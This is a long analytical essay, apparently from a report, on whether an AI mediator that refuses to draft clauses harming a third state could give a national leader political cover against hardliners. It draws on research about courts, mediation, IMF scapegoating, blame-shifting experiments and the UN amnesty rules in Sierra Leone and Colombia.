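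Most territorial disputes never reach the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. Davis and Morse (2018), in *Protecting Trade by Legalizing Political Disputes*, cite a count of 82 territorial disputes between 1960 and 2000, of which 18 led to an ICJ case. They regard this 22 percent as surprisingly high for a court that cannot enforce its judgments. In the other 64 disputes, whatever cover the ICJ could offer was not enough to bring the case there. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, so one leader's wish for cover is never sufficient.

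### Other reasons for going to court

All these statistics relate a leader's circumstances to a choice, so the motive has to be inferred. Accountable leaders, for example, may go to court more often for reasons that have little to do with avoiding blame.

One possibility is that accountable leaders' earlier talks have failed more often. *Law, Settlement Failure, and the Timing of Litigation in Interstate Territorial Disputes* (McDowell, 2018) found that the number and type of failed settlement attempts both predicted proposals to litigate. An invented example shows how this could produce a pattern like Allee and Huth's. Suppose that leaders, accountable or not, go to court in 20 percent of disputes with a long record of failure and in 5 percent of the others. Suppose also that 60 out of 100 disputes with accountable leaders have a long record of failure, compared with 20 out of 100 with unaccountable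 leaders.

| | Long record of failure | Other disputes | Total that go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 disputes with accountable leaders | 12 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 14 |
| 100 disputes with unaccountable leaders | 4 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 8 |

Accountable leaders go to court almost twice as often here, although accountability has no direct effect on the choice. The cover explanation could still be right, depending on why their talks kept failing. Fear of punishment was behind the lawsuits if talks failed because leaders couldn't win support at home for a concession, but not if they failed because the two states wanted incompatible things. A researcher who adjusted for past failures might therefore remove part of the effect of cover along with that of the rival explanation.

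Some governments may go to court because the law favours them and they expect to win. Huth, Croco and Appel (2013), in *Bringing Law to the Table*, argue that when legal principles are clear and one state has the stronger claim, the principles can suggest where to settle, and the favoured state will push for good terms. McDowell's results somewhat weaken this explanation. Clear legal arguments alone did not predict litigation proposals, though they strengthened the effect of earlier attempts to settle, and clarity mattered more than having the better case.

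Davis and Morse argue that governments may also go to court to protect trade, because a political quarrel makes trade riskier and a lawsuit can isolate the quarrel from the rest of the relationship. Using data on 190 countries from 1960 to 2013, they found that states were more likely to file ICJ cases against important trading partners than against states they traded little with. They also say that courts let leaders shift blame, and that even the loser may find something favourable to cite in a mixed judgment. A government could want both benefits from the same lawsuit. The trade motive would mislead us about cover only if accountable governments also tended to have more trade at stake in their disputes.

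The rival explanation most nearly opposite to cover is that leaders sue to look tough. Davis, in a book on disputes in the World Trade Organization (WTO), argues that democratic checks and balances push governments towards public lawsuits and away from informal settlements, and that litigation helps them signal resolve. Democracies use the WTO's dispute system most, both as complainants and as defendants. Both explanations therefore predict that accountable leaders will litigate, but in Davis's the leader goes to court to show her public that she is fighting. A leader can also look tough first and get cover later, since she may find it easier to comply after fighting a case in public and losing. A's leader could try something similar by loudly demanding the water clause from a mediator that she knows will refuse it.

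Prawer, in a thesis that combines data analysis with historical records, argues that the evidence does not support existing theories of how states choose a method of dispute resolution. This is a minority view, since several statistical studies point to domestic politics. Those studies do not rule it out, however, because none of them has direct evidence of what leaders were thinking.

A stronger test would compare rulings that offer more cover with rulings that offer less. Creamer's *Dilemmas of Delegation* (2016) comes close to this for the WTO. She argues that WTO judges write rulings that make it politically easier to change a trade policy, for instance by validating part of the measure even when the government loses the case. If such language provides cover, governments that receive more of it should comply more often and sooner. Creamer found that greater validation made compliance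 more likely and faster when it required legislation, but had no observable effect when the executive could comply on its own.

This pattern makes sense if cover helps an executive deal with people whose votes it needs. It also suggests that cover may help somewhat against blockers, who were mostly immune to it in the payoff comparison. But a ruling that upholds more of a measure may leave the legislature with less to change, which would make compliance easier even if no one cared about blame. And a legislature that defies the WTO risks trade retaliation, whereas A's hardliners face no new penalty for rejecting a settlement without the water clause.

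Creamer's finding also bears on how a mediator should refuse. If the mediator flatly refuses, it tells A's hardliners that they were wrong. It could instead acknowledge that A's border districts are short of water, decline to help cut off C, and offer to draft a clause on storage or shared use. The leader would have something to show at home. This would resemble the partial validation in a WTO ruling, though no one knows whether a machine's acknowledgement would matter to a parliament.

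### Which governments accept mediators

Mediation is a much closer model than a court's ruling for an AI system that only helps with drafting. Beardsley (2010), in *Pain, pressure and political cover*, examined international crises since the First World War to see when the parties turned to mediators. He suggests that a mediator can help a leader by obscuring who is responsible for a disappointing outcome or by signalling that compromise is prudent. These correspond to taking the blame and changing minds.

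Beardsley found that mediation was more likely when leaders faced higher potential audience costs for seeking peace, and also when they were more inclined to make concessions. Leaders who risk punishment at home therefore seem more willing to accept help from mediators, who cannot impose a decision, as well as from courts that can.

Severe conflicts were more likely to attract mediation, but states in them appeared to have less need of cover for their concessions. That is plausible, because a public that has lost many soldiers may accept a compromise without a mediator to excuse it. We therefore can't take the number of mediators in severe wars as a sign of how much leaders want cover. For A, this implies that the mediator's refusal would be most useful in a long, tense dispute with little fighting. In a ruinous war between A and B, many of the hardliners' followers might accept a settlement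 without the river simply to end the war.

Beardsley also found that mediation was less likely when neighbouring states had more potential to intervene, although he had expected that outside states with a stake in a crisis might lobby to mediate it. The reason isn't clear. But C is a neighbour with a very large stake, so the finding is a reason not to assume that A and B would welcome a third party whenever outsiders have a lot to lose.

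Leaders also accept mediators for reasons that have nothing to do with cover. A government that doesn't intend to settle may want time to rearm, or may want to look peaceful to foreign donors. Beardsley (2009), in *Intervention without leverage*, considers such insincere motives while trying to explain why weak mediators are so common, and discusses the ceasefire that Norway brokered in Sri Lanka in 2002. An AI mediator would also be weak, because it would have no troops or money of its own. If A's leader agreed to use one, she might want protection from her hardliners, or she might only want a pause in the fighting.

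An agreement reached with a mediator may not last. Beardsley (2008) argues in *Agreement without peace?*, a study of crises from 1918 to 2001, that mediation helps the parties find terms in the short run but can create artificial incentives to sign. When the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, the agreement may prove less durable than one they would have reached by themselves. An AI mediator with nothing to offer or threaten would create fewer of these incentives, but the cover it provides could also fade. Hardliners may accept during the talks that the clause is unavailable, then demand it five years later, when the mediator has gone and the river still flows through the strip.

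### Why a mediator gives less cover than a court

Beardsley and Lo (2014), in *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions*, compared mediation with legal dispute resolution (arbitration and adjudication). They separate concessions by challengers, the states that want to change the status quo, from concessions by defenders, the states that want to keep it. They expect challengers mainly to need political cover, and defenders mainly to face a commitment problem, meaning that they can't be sure the other side will keep its part of the bargain. In a land dispute, a challenger that drops its claim gives up something it never held and must explain this at home, while a defender that hands over a valley has to worry that the challenger will ask for the next one.

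Researchers found that legal dispute resolution made both sides much more likely to make concessions, including major one-sided ones. Mediation increased only minor concessions by challengers. It helped most with one-sided concessions by challengers in highly salient disputes, where leaders need the most cover. Legal methods increased one-sided concessions most when earlier attempts at resolution had failed and left the parties distrustful.

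A leader who loses in court can tell her opponents that refusing to comply would break a commitment the country has already made. A leader who signs a mediated agreement can say that the mediator recommended the terms or that nothing better was on offer, but signing was still her choice, and her opponents can reply that she should have walked out. This is probably why mediation seems to help with small concessions but not large ones. However, Beardsley and Lo's comparison shows only a difference in outcomes, which can't by itself establish what domestic audiences believed. States also choose their method, so the disputes that go to court may differ from those that go to mediators in ways that make concessions easier.

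The water clause would fall on the more favourable side of this divide. C receives the river now and A's hardliners want to change that, so A would be a challenger giving up a claim, the one kind of concession that mediation seems to encourage. The dispute is also highly salient in A. The size of the concession is the unfavourable factor. If A's public regards the river as a detail of the border settlement, the evidence on mediation gives some hope. If the hardliners have persuaded people that the river is the whole point of the talks, the evidence suggests that a mediator would not give the leader enough cover to drop the demand.

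A human envoy who dislikes a clause can usually be persuaded to accept it, or can stay silent while the parties add it, and A's hardliners know this. An AI mediator that never drafts clauses that harm outsiders gives the leader a firmer answer on that one point, and might therefore provide more cover than the average mediator in Beardsley and Lo's data. But it still can't bind A or B, so its refusal helps only to the extent that the two states would find it difficult or embarrassing to write the clause themselves.

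A and B could close the gap by agreeing to be bound by the mediator's refusals, which would make it something like an arbitrator for clauses that harm outsiders. The leader would get more cover, because including such a clause would break a promise to B. But she would also be making a much larger commitment at the outset, and her hardliners would have a better reason to fight the choice of mediator.

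### The IMF as a scapegoat

Lenders are a third source of cover, and they also provide money. The scapegoat hypothesis is that governments enter IMF programmes partly to blame the Fund for reforms they wanted anyway. This works only if people hold the Fund responsible. Vreeland's argument about veto players doesn't require that, because a legislator who fears that creditors will leave may vote for an austerity budget even knowing that the president wanted it.

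The obvious rival explanation for most borrowers is that they needed the loan. A government that cannot pay for imports will sign with the Fund whatever it thinks of the reforms. But that explanation doesn't fit Uruguay in 1990, and the Nigerian officials who wanted "alibis" admitted to a political motive. These cases are good evidence that some governments have wanted the Fund's conditions for domestic reasons, though they don't show how common such governments are.

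There is better evidence that some governments look for a scapegoat than that the scapegoat takes the blame, which is harder to test. Comparing how long leaders stay in office with and without an IMF programme can mislead, because governments tend to sign during economic crises, which end political careers. Leaders with programmes could lose office sooner than other leaders even if blaming the Fund had helped them. A fair comparison needs leaders in equally bad economies, and even then the ones who sign may be those who already expect to survive the public's anger. Survey experiments avoid some of these problems by assigning the outside body at random.

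A restricted mediator offers no loan, so the need for money, the main rival explanation for IMF programmes, could not explain choosing one. If a government chose a restricted mediator when an equally capable unrestricted one was available, the choice would be the same kind of evidence as Uruguay's. It would not be conclusive, because the government might have wanted to reassure C, or B might have insisted on a restricted mediator.

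### Leaders who keep their hands free

Many leaders avoid limits on their choices, which suggests that such limits are less useful to them than the evidence above implies. Gent and Shannon (2011) note in *Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management* that states rarely use binding arbitration and adjudication, although both are highly effective at ending disputes. They relate this to decision control, a state's power to accept or reject the terms. A state that has given up this power may try to take it back. Davis and Morse cite the United States, which withdrew from the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction because of the case Nicaragua brought over American support for insurgents there.

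Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, makes the most sweeping case against self-imposed limits. He concludes that states and leaders avoid tying their own hands and make flexible commitments instead, because a government that has given up its freedom to choose may be dragged into the wrong war, which in the nuclear age could mean annihilation. He rejects the view of Schelling and later writers that states tie their hands to make their threats believable. In their account of the Cold War, governments signed alliance treaties they could not break without disgrace, stationed small forces abroad whose deaths would force them to intervene, and even considered giving computers the power to start a war.

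Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, found a milder form of the same caution in alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003. Alliances among democracies were more likely to include promises to consult in a future crisis, as opposed to promises to fight. They argue that democratic leaders are careful about what they promise because they face serious consequences for breaking their word. This result is in some tension with Allee and Huth's, since accountability at home seems to make leaders more willing to let a court decide a border but less willing to promise military help.

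The two findings may be compatible. A court case concerns one existing dispute, and the leader can estimate what she might lose, whereas an alliance may oblige her successor to fight over something no one has thought of yet. A restricted mediator is closer to the court, since A's leader knows before the talks which class of clause she will lose, though she can't foresee every clause the rule will cover. Unlike a court or an ally, the mediator can't oblige her to do anything. At worst it can withhold its help, and she can then dismiss it and carry on. Reiter's main reason for avoiding tied hands, the fear of having to fight the wrong war, is therefore a weak objection to this arrangement.

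An easy exit weakens the excuse that the mediator gives A's leader. If she can dismiss the mediator at any time, her hardliners will ask why she hasn't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accepting an arrangement with an easy exit lowers her payoff by only 0.5 (k) but shifts just 30 percent of the blame (s). Accepting a firmer arrangement, in which A and B have promised each other to use no other drafter, lowers her payoff by 2 and shifts 80 percent. With p at 10, she loses 7.5 in total under the loose arrangement and 4 under the firm one. The −7 leader, who loses 7 by accepting the clause, would therefore choose only the firm arrangement. But if leaders dislike binding themselves as much as Reiter believes, accepting the firm arrangement might lower her payoff by 6. Her total loss would then be 8, and she would do better to accept the clause and give her hardliners the river.

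## Do citizens blame a leader less when an outside body decides?

Whether A's leader gained from a restricted mediator depended heavily on s, the share of blame that shifts to the mediator. The values of s were invented. Researchers can get closer to a real value by giving randomly chosen people different versions of the same story and asking how they judge the leader. If the versions differ only in whether an outside body is involved, its involvement probably explains any difference in approval. But none of the experiments below involves a leader who refuses her own side's demand to harm a third country. The surveys ask about concessions to a foreign rival, and the laboratory games are about dividing money.

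### A court ruling on disputed islands

In an online experiment published in 2017, 494 Indian respondents read about three small, uninhabited islands in the Bay of Bengal that Britain had handed to India five years earlier. China or Pakistan, depending on the version, demanded all three, and the Indian government decided to give up two. Some respondents read only that the government had decided this after weeks of internal deliberation. Others read that it had decided this after an international court ruled that India had to give up two islands.

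Respondents who read about the court approved of the concession more. They answered on a five-point scale from strong disapproval to strong approval. Using an ordered logit model, the researchers estimated that reading about the court multiplied the odds of an answer above any given point on the scale by about 3.0 when the rival was China and 2.6 when it was Pakistan. The model's coefficients, which are the natural logarithms of these odds ratios, were 1.092 and 0.969.

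An odds ratio of 3 triples the odds of approval, not the number of people who approve. If 30 percent would approve without the court, the odds are 30 to 70. Tripling them gives 90 to 70, so 56 percent approve. The estimates are also imprecise, because each version had only about 240 people. The standard errors imply 95 percent ranges of roughly 1.8 to 4.8 for China and 1.6 to 4.3 for Pakistan.

The ruling also roughly doubled the odds that respondents regarded a compromise as fair. Some of the extra approval may therefore have come from persuasion rather than from blaming the court. A restricted mediator would have less of this effect, because its refusal would follow from a fixed rule against harming outsiders, not from weighing A's claim to the river against C's.

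The researchers also report that legal settlement "mediates the emotional fallout" of a concession, by which they seem to mean that it reduces the emotional reaction. Their tables only partly support this. Respondents rated how likely they were to feel angry and to consider the decision a national embarrassment, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The court lowered the odds of greater anger by about 40 percent when the rival was Pakistan, but made no difference when the rival was China. For embarrassment, the court's coefficients were positive, at 0.463 for China and 0.573 for Pakistan. If the researchers kept the questionnaire's scale, the court multiplied the odds of a higher embarrassment rating by about 1.6 for China and 1.8 for Pakistan.

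If the researchers reversed the embarrassment scale before the analysis, the same numbers would mean less embarrassment. They do seem to have reversed at least one item. People with high scores for "trust" in the rival were less willing to make concessions and angrier about them, which makes sense only if a high score means distrust. But these people also scored higher on embarrassment, as one would expect if a high score means more of it. So the embarrassment item probably wasn't reversed, and the lower anger towards Pakistan is the only sign that a ruling made the loss less upsetting. A ruling may make people more willing to accept a loss while also making it more humiliating, perhaps because a foreign body has publicly decided against their country. Similarly, a mediator's refusal might raise approval of A's leader and still leave many people in A resentful.

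The respondents were reacting to a court that gave India orders, which a mediator cannot do. The difference between a ruling and an opinion seems to matter. Matsumura (2019), in *A WTO Ruling Matters*, found that people supported their government's breach of trade agreements less after an adverse WTO ruling than after a foreign government accused it of the same breach. The effect also depended on how well the country that won the case kept to the agreements itself. By analogy, A's public might pay less attention to the mediator's refusal if C had a record of taking other countries' water.

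### Backing down after the loss of an island

An experiment in Japan comes closer to mediation. In December 2021, for *To war or not to war*, Nguyen Cao asked 1,905 Japanese adults to imagine that China had occupied one of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. In the story, the Japanese government first takes a tough stance and then backs down. Five groups each read one explanation for the reversal, and a sixth read none. The results below are average scores on a scale from −2 (strongly disapprove) to 2 (strongly approve).

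| Government's explanation for backing down | Approve | Gain over no explanation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | – | −0.52 |
| It will take China to an international court | 42% | 21 points | 0.08 |
| Retaking the island would cost many lives | 38% | 17 points | −0.07 |
| China threatens war | 36% | 15 points | −0.17 |
| It is calling for United Nations (UN) mediation | 35% | 14 points | −0.14 |
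| China threatens economic sanctions | 22% | 1 point | −0.45 |

Every explanation except sanctions helped, but none won over a majority. The ranking of the four that helped is uncertain. If the six groups had about 318 people each, chance alone could produce a gap of seven or eight points between two of them, so it could account for the court's 7-point lead over UN mediation.

The court result is also weaker evidence for political cover than it looks. The government in this story was announcing a lawsuit, not obeying an award. Nguyen Cao classes a lawsuit as a limited form of retaliation, and many respondents may have expected Japan to win. They may have approved because their government was still fighting. A's leader would get this kind of approval only if she seemed to be fighting for the river.

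The UN result is the closest available evidence on the approval a mediator might bring, although the UN in the story has not yet recommended or refused anything. The gain also seems fairly stable across mild and severe crises. In an earlier Japanese experiment by Kohama, Quek and Tago, in which Japan had not lost any territory, support for backing down was about 45 percent without an explanation and about 60 percent with UN mediation. Mediation added about 15 points in this mild crisis, compared with 14 in a severe one.

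But the government did just as well by talking about casualties or war, which required no outside body. A's leader could likewise tell her public that cutting off C's water would start a war. In the payoff comparison, p is the punishment she would suffer for refusing the clause on her own, and she would presumably give the best reason she had. So the mediator contributes only what it adds to that reason. The experiment doesn't show how much this would be, because each respondent read at most one explanation.

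### Blame for a delegated decision

Survey respondents can disapprove of a government for free, but in laboratory experiments people can pay to punish someone, and researchers can see whom they choose. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points worth real money. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or keep 9, give 9 to player B and leave 1 each for the other two. He could also hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the two other players could spend a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group. The table shows the average number of points A and B lost after an unfair division.

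| Who chose the unfair division | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A himself, though he could have delegated to B | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A himself, though he could have delegated to a die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B reduced A's punishment by 69 percent, and players directed most of their anger at B instead. The players in A's position seemed to expect this. Only 17 percent delegated when no one could punish them, compared with 56 percent when someone could. When Bartling and Fischbacher had other students play ten rounds in changing groups, the pattern of punishment stayed the same and delegation became more common. Experience alone therefore did not teach people to see through the tactic. A's hardliners might learn more, because they would watch the same leader for years.

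The people who punish in this game have just lost money because of the decision, so they are somewhat like hardliners who have lost a clause. But B is a much better target for blame than a restricted mediator, because he chooses freely and gains 4 points by being unfair, while the mediator follows a rule and gains nothing when A's coalition loses the water clause.

### When the delegate has no real choice

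The die removes the delegate's freedom to choose. All the players knew it had a 40 percent chance of picking the unfair division. Delegating to it reduced A's punishment by 36 percent, about half the reduction from delegating to B. Even so, this result may overstate how much blame a leader would avoid by using a mediator with a fixed rule. A player who delegated to the die gave the others a 60 percent chance of a fair division, while a leader who chooses a restricted mediator gives her hardliners no chance of getting the clause from it.

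Bartling and Fischbacher's explanation of blame makes this difference important. In their measure, people are responsible for a bad outcome in proportion to how much they raised its probability. Let u be the probability of the unfair division before anyone acts, and d the probability that the delegate will choose it. When A delegates and the delegate is unfair, the probability rises first from u to d, because of A, and then from d to 1, because of the delegate. As long as d is larger than u, their shares of the responsibility are:

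```
Delegator:   (d - u) / (1 - u)
Delegate:    (1 - d) / (1 - u)
```

In the main experiment, u was about 0.39 and d was 0.40, so A's share was only 2 percent. If the delegate is certain to be unfair, d is 1, and the delegator's share is 100 percent whatever the value of u, while the delegate's is zero. A restricted mediator is certain to refuse the water clause. On this measure, everyone who knew the rule would hold A's leader fully responsible, because she lost the clause when she chose the mediator, and s would be zero.

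The measure also assigns full responsibility to a player who delegates to a die, but players who did so escaped about a third of the punishment. In *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, an experiment based on the same game, delegating ruled out a fair division. Players who delegated still lost less to punishment than those who made a selfish choice directly, and the powerless intermediary lost more. In the published version, the intermediary received this extra punishment when it could choose between two unfair divisions, but not when it could only start a random draw. People apparently look for someone who made a choice, however trivial, which a mediator applying a fixed rule does not do.

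A's leader needs her hardliners to be less angry with her, but they don't have to be angry with the mediator instead. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which a player could take all of an intermediary's $10, leaving the intermediary nothing to share with a third player. Observers punished this player less than one who kept the money directly, even though they could not punish the intermediary. So blame can decrease without shifting to someone else. This is the most encouraging laboratory result for a mediator with a fixed rule, because such a mediator may be hard to get angry with and still make the leader's part in the outcome less obvious.

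The tactic can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott studied decision makers who made the decision themselves and used a spokesperson only to announce it. When blame could be shifted, recipients of an unfair division punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily than when the decision maker announced it in person. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message. If A's hardliners came to see the mediator as their leader's mouthpiece, s could be negative, and a mediator that explained its refusal in the wrong tone might make matters worse.

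### Proposing the compromise oneself

A leader may do better by taking the lead, according to Brutger (2020) in *The Power of Compromise*, though the argument so far assumes that she does better when someone else seems responsible. Brutger ran four survey experiments with American respondents, three of them about a country that invades its neighbour to take territory. In the main versions, the president threatens to push the invader back and then does not fight. Some respondents read that the invader took 20 percent of the disputed land, while others read that a settlement gave it the same 20 percent. Approval of the president was about 15 points higher with the settlement in one experiment and 14 points higher in another.

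Brutger also varied whether the president or the foreign leader had proposed the settlement. Approval was highest when the president had proposed it and belonged to the respondent's own party. *The Power of Compromise* concludes that leaders who initiate compromises can reduce or even eliminate the political damage at home. One reason seems to be reputation. In a statistical analysis of one experiment, respondents' belief that the president's reputation had suffered less accounted for about 58 percent of the settlement's effect on approval.

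A leader who wants cover usually tries to look reluctant, as Chancellor Schmidt did at Bonn. If Brutger's result applies to her, she loses approval by appearing to be led by others, and she may lose credit too. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, repeated Bartling and Fischbacher's game with rewards in place of punishment. They found that people rewarded a player more for making a fair choice himself than for leaving the decision to a delegate who then chose fairly. Citizens of A who sympathised with C would probably give their leader little credit for a refusal that came from the mediator.

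Brutger's experiments conflict with the research on cover less than they seem to. In them, the alternative to leading was to accept an adversary's proposal, which looks weaker than accepting a neutral body's limits. The mediator's refusal also isn't a proposal, so A's leader could let it refuse the water clause and then propose her own plan to build reservoirs in the border districts. The refusal would explain what her supporters had lost, and she could still claim credit for the reservoirs.

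### Did hardliners move, or only moderates?

For A's leader, her hardliners' opinion matters more than average approval, but most of these experiments provide little evidence about hardliners. The Indian study measured political ideology, distrust of the rival and perceived threat. Distrustful respondents were clearly less willing to give up islands, whichever rival they read about. Respondents further to the right were also less willing when the rival was Pakistan. In that version, the court increased willingness as much as moving almost eight points to the left on an eleven-point ideology scale. But the statistical model assumes the court multiplied everyone's odds of being willing by the same amount, so it cannot show whether hardliners responded less than others.

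Even if the court multiplied hardliners' odds of approving by as much as moderates', few hardliners would change sides. Suppose that it triples everyone's odds, and that 40 percent of moderates and 5 percent of hardliners would approve without it. Approval then rises by 27 points among moderates, to 67 percent, but by only 9 points among hardliners, to 14 percent. The main results of the Japanese experiment do not separate hawks from doves, so the 14-point gain from UN mediation could have come almost entirely from people who were already close to approving.

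In Brutger's experiments, Democrats rated compromise higher than Republicans did, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 0.69 in another, although the larger difference was statistically weaker. He argues that Republican presidents therefore have more room to compromise. The approval rates only partly support this. A settlement raised approval more for a Republican president than for a Democratic one in one experiment (18.5 percentage points against 10.2) but less in the other (13.4 against 16.5).

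The closest match to A's leader would be a Republican president who accepts someone else's terms in front of a Republican audience. A randomisation error removed that condition from the one security experiment that used a national sample. The only remaining data on it come from an online sample in which more than half of the respondents called themselves liberals. Therefore, none of these studies gives good evidence on how hardliners judge a leader from their own side who seems to have followed someone else's lead.

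Hardliners' views may also depend on what happens in the dispute. Charaniya (2025), in *War and Peace*, argues from two experiments in India that settling a territorial dispute peacefully makes people more dovish and more trusting of neighbouring states, while violence makes them more hawkish. If so, a settlement without the water clause might slowly reduce the number of people who want to punish A's leader for it, though she would still have to survive their anger when she signed.

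### A rough value for the share of blame

One can estimate s from these results by calculating the fraction of the punishment that disappeared when an outside body was involved. In the laboratory games, the punishment is the number of points taken from the delegator. In the Japanese survey, it is the percentage of people who withheld approval.

| Comparison | Without the outside body | With it | Implied s |
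|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, human delegate with a free choice | 4.27 points | 1.31 points | 0.69 |
| Laboratory, die | 4.64 points | 2.98 points | 0.36 |
| Japan, suing China in an international court | 79% | 58% | 0.27 |
| Japan, UN mediation | 79% | 65% | 0.18 |

If 21 percent had approved in India without the court, as in Japan, odds ratios of 2.6 and 3.0 would raise approval to between 41 and 44 percent. That would give an s of 0.26 to 0.29, similar to the value from the Japanese lawsuit. But the Indian baseline may have been quite different.

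The survey estimates rest on three assumptions. First, they count everyone who withholds approval, including people with no opinion, as punishing the leader equally. Second, they assume that everyone would approve of the leader if there were nothing to blame her for. If only half the public would, backing down lowers the Japanese government's approval by 29 points and UN mediation restores 14 of them, so s is 0.48. Third, they assume that the leader has no good explanation of her own. If mediation only wins her the approval she could have won by talking about casualties, s is zero.

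A plausible range for a mediator is therefore 0 to about 0.5, and a value near 0.2 is easier to defend than the 0.6 in the first payoff comparison. The earlier comparison showed that at 0.2 the restricted mediator attracts only the −12 leader, who would have refused the water clause anyway.

The value of s may be even lower if hardliners would do most of the punishing. UN mediation roughly doubled the odds of approval in Japan. If 5 percent of hardliners would otherwise approve, doubling the odds raises their approval to between 9 and 10 percent, which implies an s of about 0.05. This probably understates the effect, because it doesn't count people who move from strong to mild disapproval. But if the estimate is roughly right, even the −12 leader, who needs s above 0.1, would do better to choose an unrestricted mediator and refuse the clause herself.

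## Have leaders used rules that protect outsiders to refuse hardliners and allies?

The experiments measured how people judge fictional leaders in fictional crises. Historical cases can sometimes show what a real leader privately wanted while blaming, or preparing to blame, someone else. Four episodes resemble the position of A's leader in different ways: the United Nations (UN) rule against amnesties for atrocities, the decision to end the 1991 Gulf War without marching on Baghdad, Israel's restraint under Iraqi missile attack in the same war, and a plan that President Kennedy kept in reserve during the Cuban missile crisis. Only the first involves a rule written to protect people who are not part of the talks. The other three are better evidence of how leaders use external limits than of whether such limits help outsiders.

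### The UN rule on amnesties

On 6 January 1999, rebels of the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) and an allied force attacked Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, using residents as a human shield to get past checkpoints. Tejan-Cole's *Painful peace* describes almost three weeks of occupation and atrocities. Six months later, President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah's government signed a peace agreement with the RUF in Lomé, Togo. The agreement gave the rebels an amnesty and put their leader, Foday Sankoh, in charge of a government commission.

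The RUF's victims had no seat at the Lomé talks, which makes them the closest counterpart to C in any of these cases. But the amnesty would deny them justice for harm the rebels had already done, whereas the water clause would cause new harm.

The UN had helped with the talks. When its representative signed, he followed the Secretary-General's instructions and added a handwritten statement that the UN did not accept the amnesty as covering genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and other serious violations of humanitarian law. The exact words are uncertain because no one, including the UN, reportedly has a copy, according to *Negotiating Peace in Sierra Leone*, which draws on interviews with many of the participants.

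The UN's objection did not help Kabbah refuse the amnesty, because the two sides had already agreed to it. There is also little sign that he wanted to refuse. Solomon Berewa, who led the government's team, later told Sierra Leone's truth commission that the RUF would not have signed without an amnesty. The disclaimer did not satisfy critics either. An official of Human Rights Watch (1999) said the UN should never have taken part in such an accord and was now covering up its mistake. Four days later, Human Rights Watch (1999) asked for a protocol, signed by both sides, that would limit the amnesty to crimes against the state. This would have made the mediator's reservation a commitment by both parties.

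The amnesty did not bring peace either. Sankoh soon attacked government forces and UN peacekeepers and took hundreds of peacekeepers hostage, and the war did not officially end for more than two years (Human Rights Watch, 2006). The disclaimer then became useful, because the Security Council recalled it when asking for a special court for Sierra Leone. The court's judges later ruled that the amnesty did not stop them from trying international crimes. Some victims got justice, but only after the settlement had broken down. A mediator that only recorded its disapproval of the water clause would protect C no better in the short run.

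UN policy has since become firmer. UN guidance opposes amnesties for the gravest crimes, even during peace negotiations. It argues that amnesties have often encouraged their beneficiaries to commit more crimes, and that some parties have made peace without an amnesty after calling one indispensable. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Negotiating justice* (2009), UN and government mediators may have instructions not to associate themselves with amnesty provisions. The UN's *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) tells UN mediators that they cannot endorse agreements containing amnesties for the gravest crimes.

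A UN mediator working under this guidance is much like a restricted mediator, but only for one kind of clause. The parties can still write the clause themselves, as they did in El Salvador. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated there for the UN, recalls in the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *On Peacemaking* a last-minute attempt to agree on a blanket amnesty, and suggests that another mediator might have been more lenient towards it. El Salvador's legislature passed a broad amnesty anyway in March 1993, days after a truth commission published its findings.

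De Soto also argues that a settlement is more likely to last if its terms come from the parties, or at least seem to. This is a problem for political cover, because if A's leader tells everyone that the mediator kept the clause out, she makes the settlement look imposed by an outsider. Her hardliners may blame her less for the missing clause but also feel less bound by the settlement.

### Colombia: the same limit used by both sides

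The clearest attempt to negotiate within this kind of limit took place in Havana between 2012 and 2016, when President Juan Manuel Santos's government was trying to end a war of more than fifty years with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC). The limit came from the International Criminal Court (ICC). Unlike a mediator, the court could act on its objections, because it can try people for atrocities when their own country is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely.

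Wierda (2019) reports in *The local impact of a global court* that the FARC's opening position was "not one day in jail". During the talks, its negotiators insisted that no deal was possible if it allowed "a single day of prison" for rebellion, according to Rappler. Former UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned that the ICC might step in if victims got no justice, Rappler also reported. Government negotiator Sergio Jaramillo said in BBC News' *Colombia* that the days of a blanket amnesty were over. According to Colombia Reports, when a former ICC prosecutor said that earlier amnesty offers were no longer legally possible, chief negotiator Humberto de la Calle replied that Colombia had never considered breaching its commitments.

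This served more as leverage against the FARC than as political cover at home. It is also doubtful that Santos secretly welcomed a strict limit. In 2012 his government sought a constitutional amendment that would allow it to suspend some cases and sentences. The ICC prosecutor's office responded with a report that it "would view with concern" measures designed to shield people from responsibility (Bates 2025, *Threats and Commitments*). The prosecutor also wrote to Colombia's Constitutional Court in July 2013. Her deputy later explained that the office had wanted to share its views confidentially before formal talks on sentencing began (quoted in Urueña 2017, *Prosecutorial Politics*).

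Santos said in a 2015 speech, printed in the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue collection, that the government wanted to honour its obligations to the court but that "trade-offs between peace and full accountability are unavoidable". He seems to have regarded those obligations as a real constraint and wanted as much room within them as possible. His government also hired two independent experts on justice after conflict, one of whom is interviewed in *Mark Freeman*.

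The FARC had a reason to take the limit seriously that A's hardliners would lack. A promise of amnesty is worth little to a commander if a foreign prosecutor can ignore it. Wierda writes that part of the government's task was to persuade the FARC that the justice arrangements would survive review by Colombia's Constitutional Court, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the ICC. The ICC had therefore made the amnesty less valuable as well as harder to get. A mediator's refusal doesn't make the water clause less valuable, because the clause would divert the river just as well if A and B wrote it themselves.

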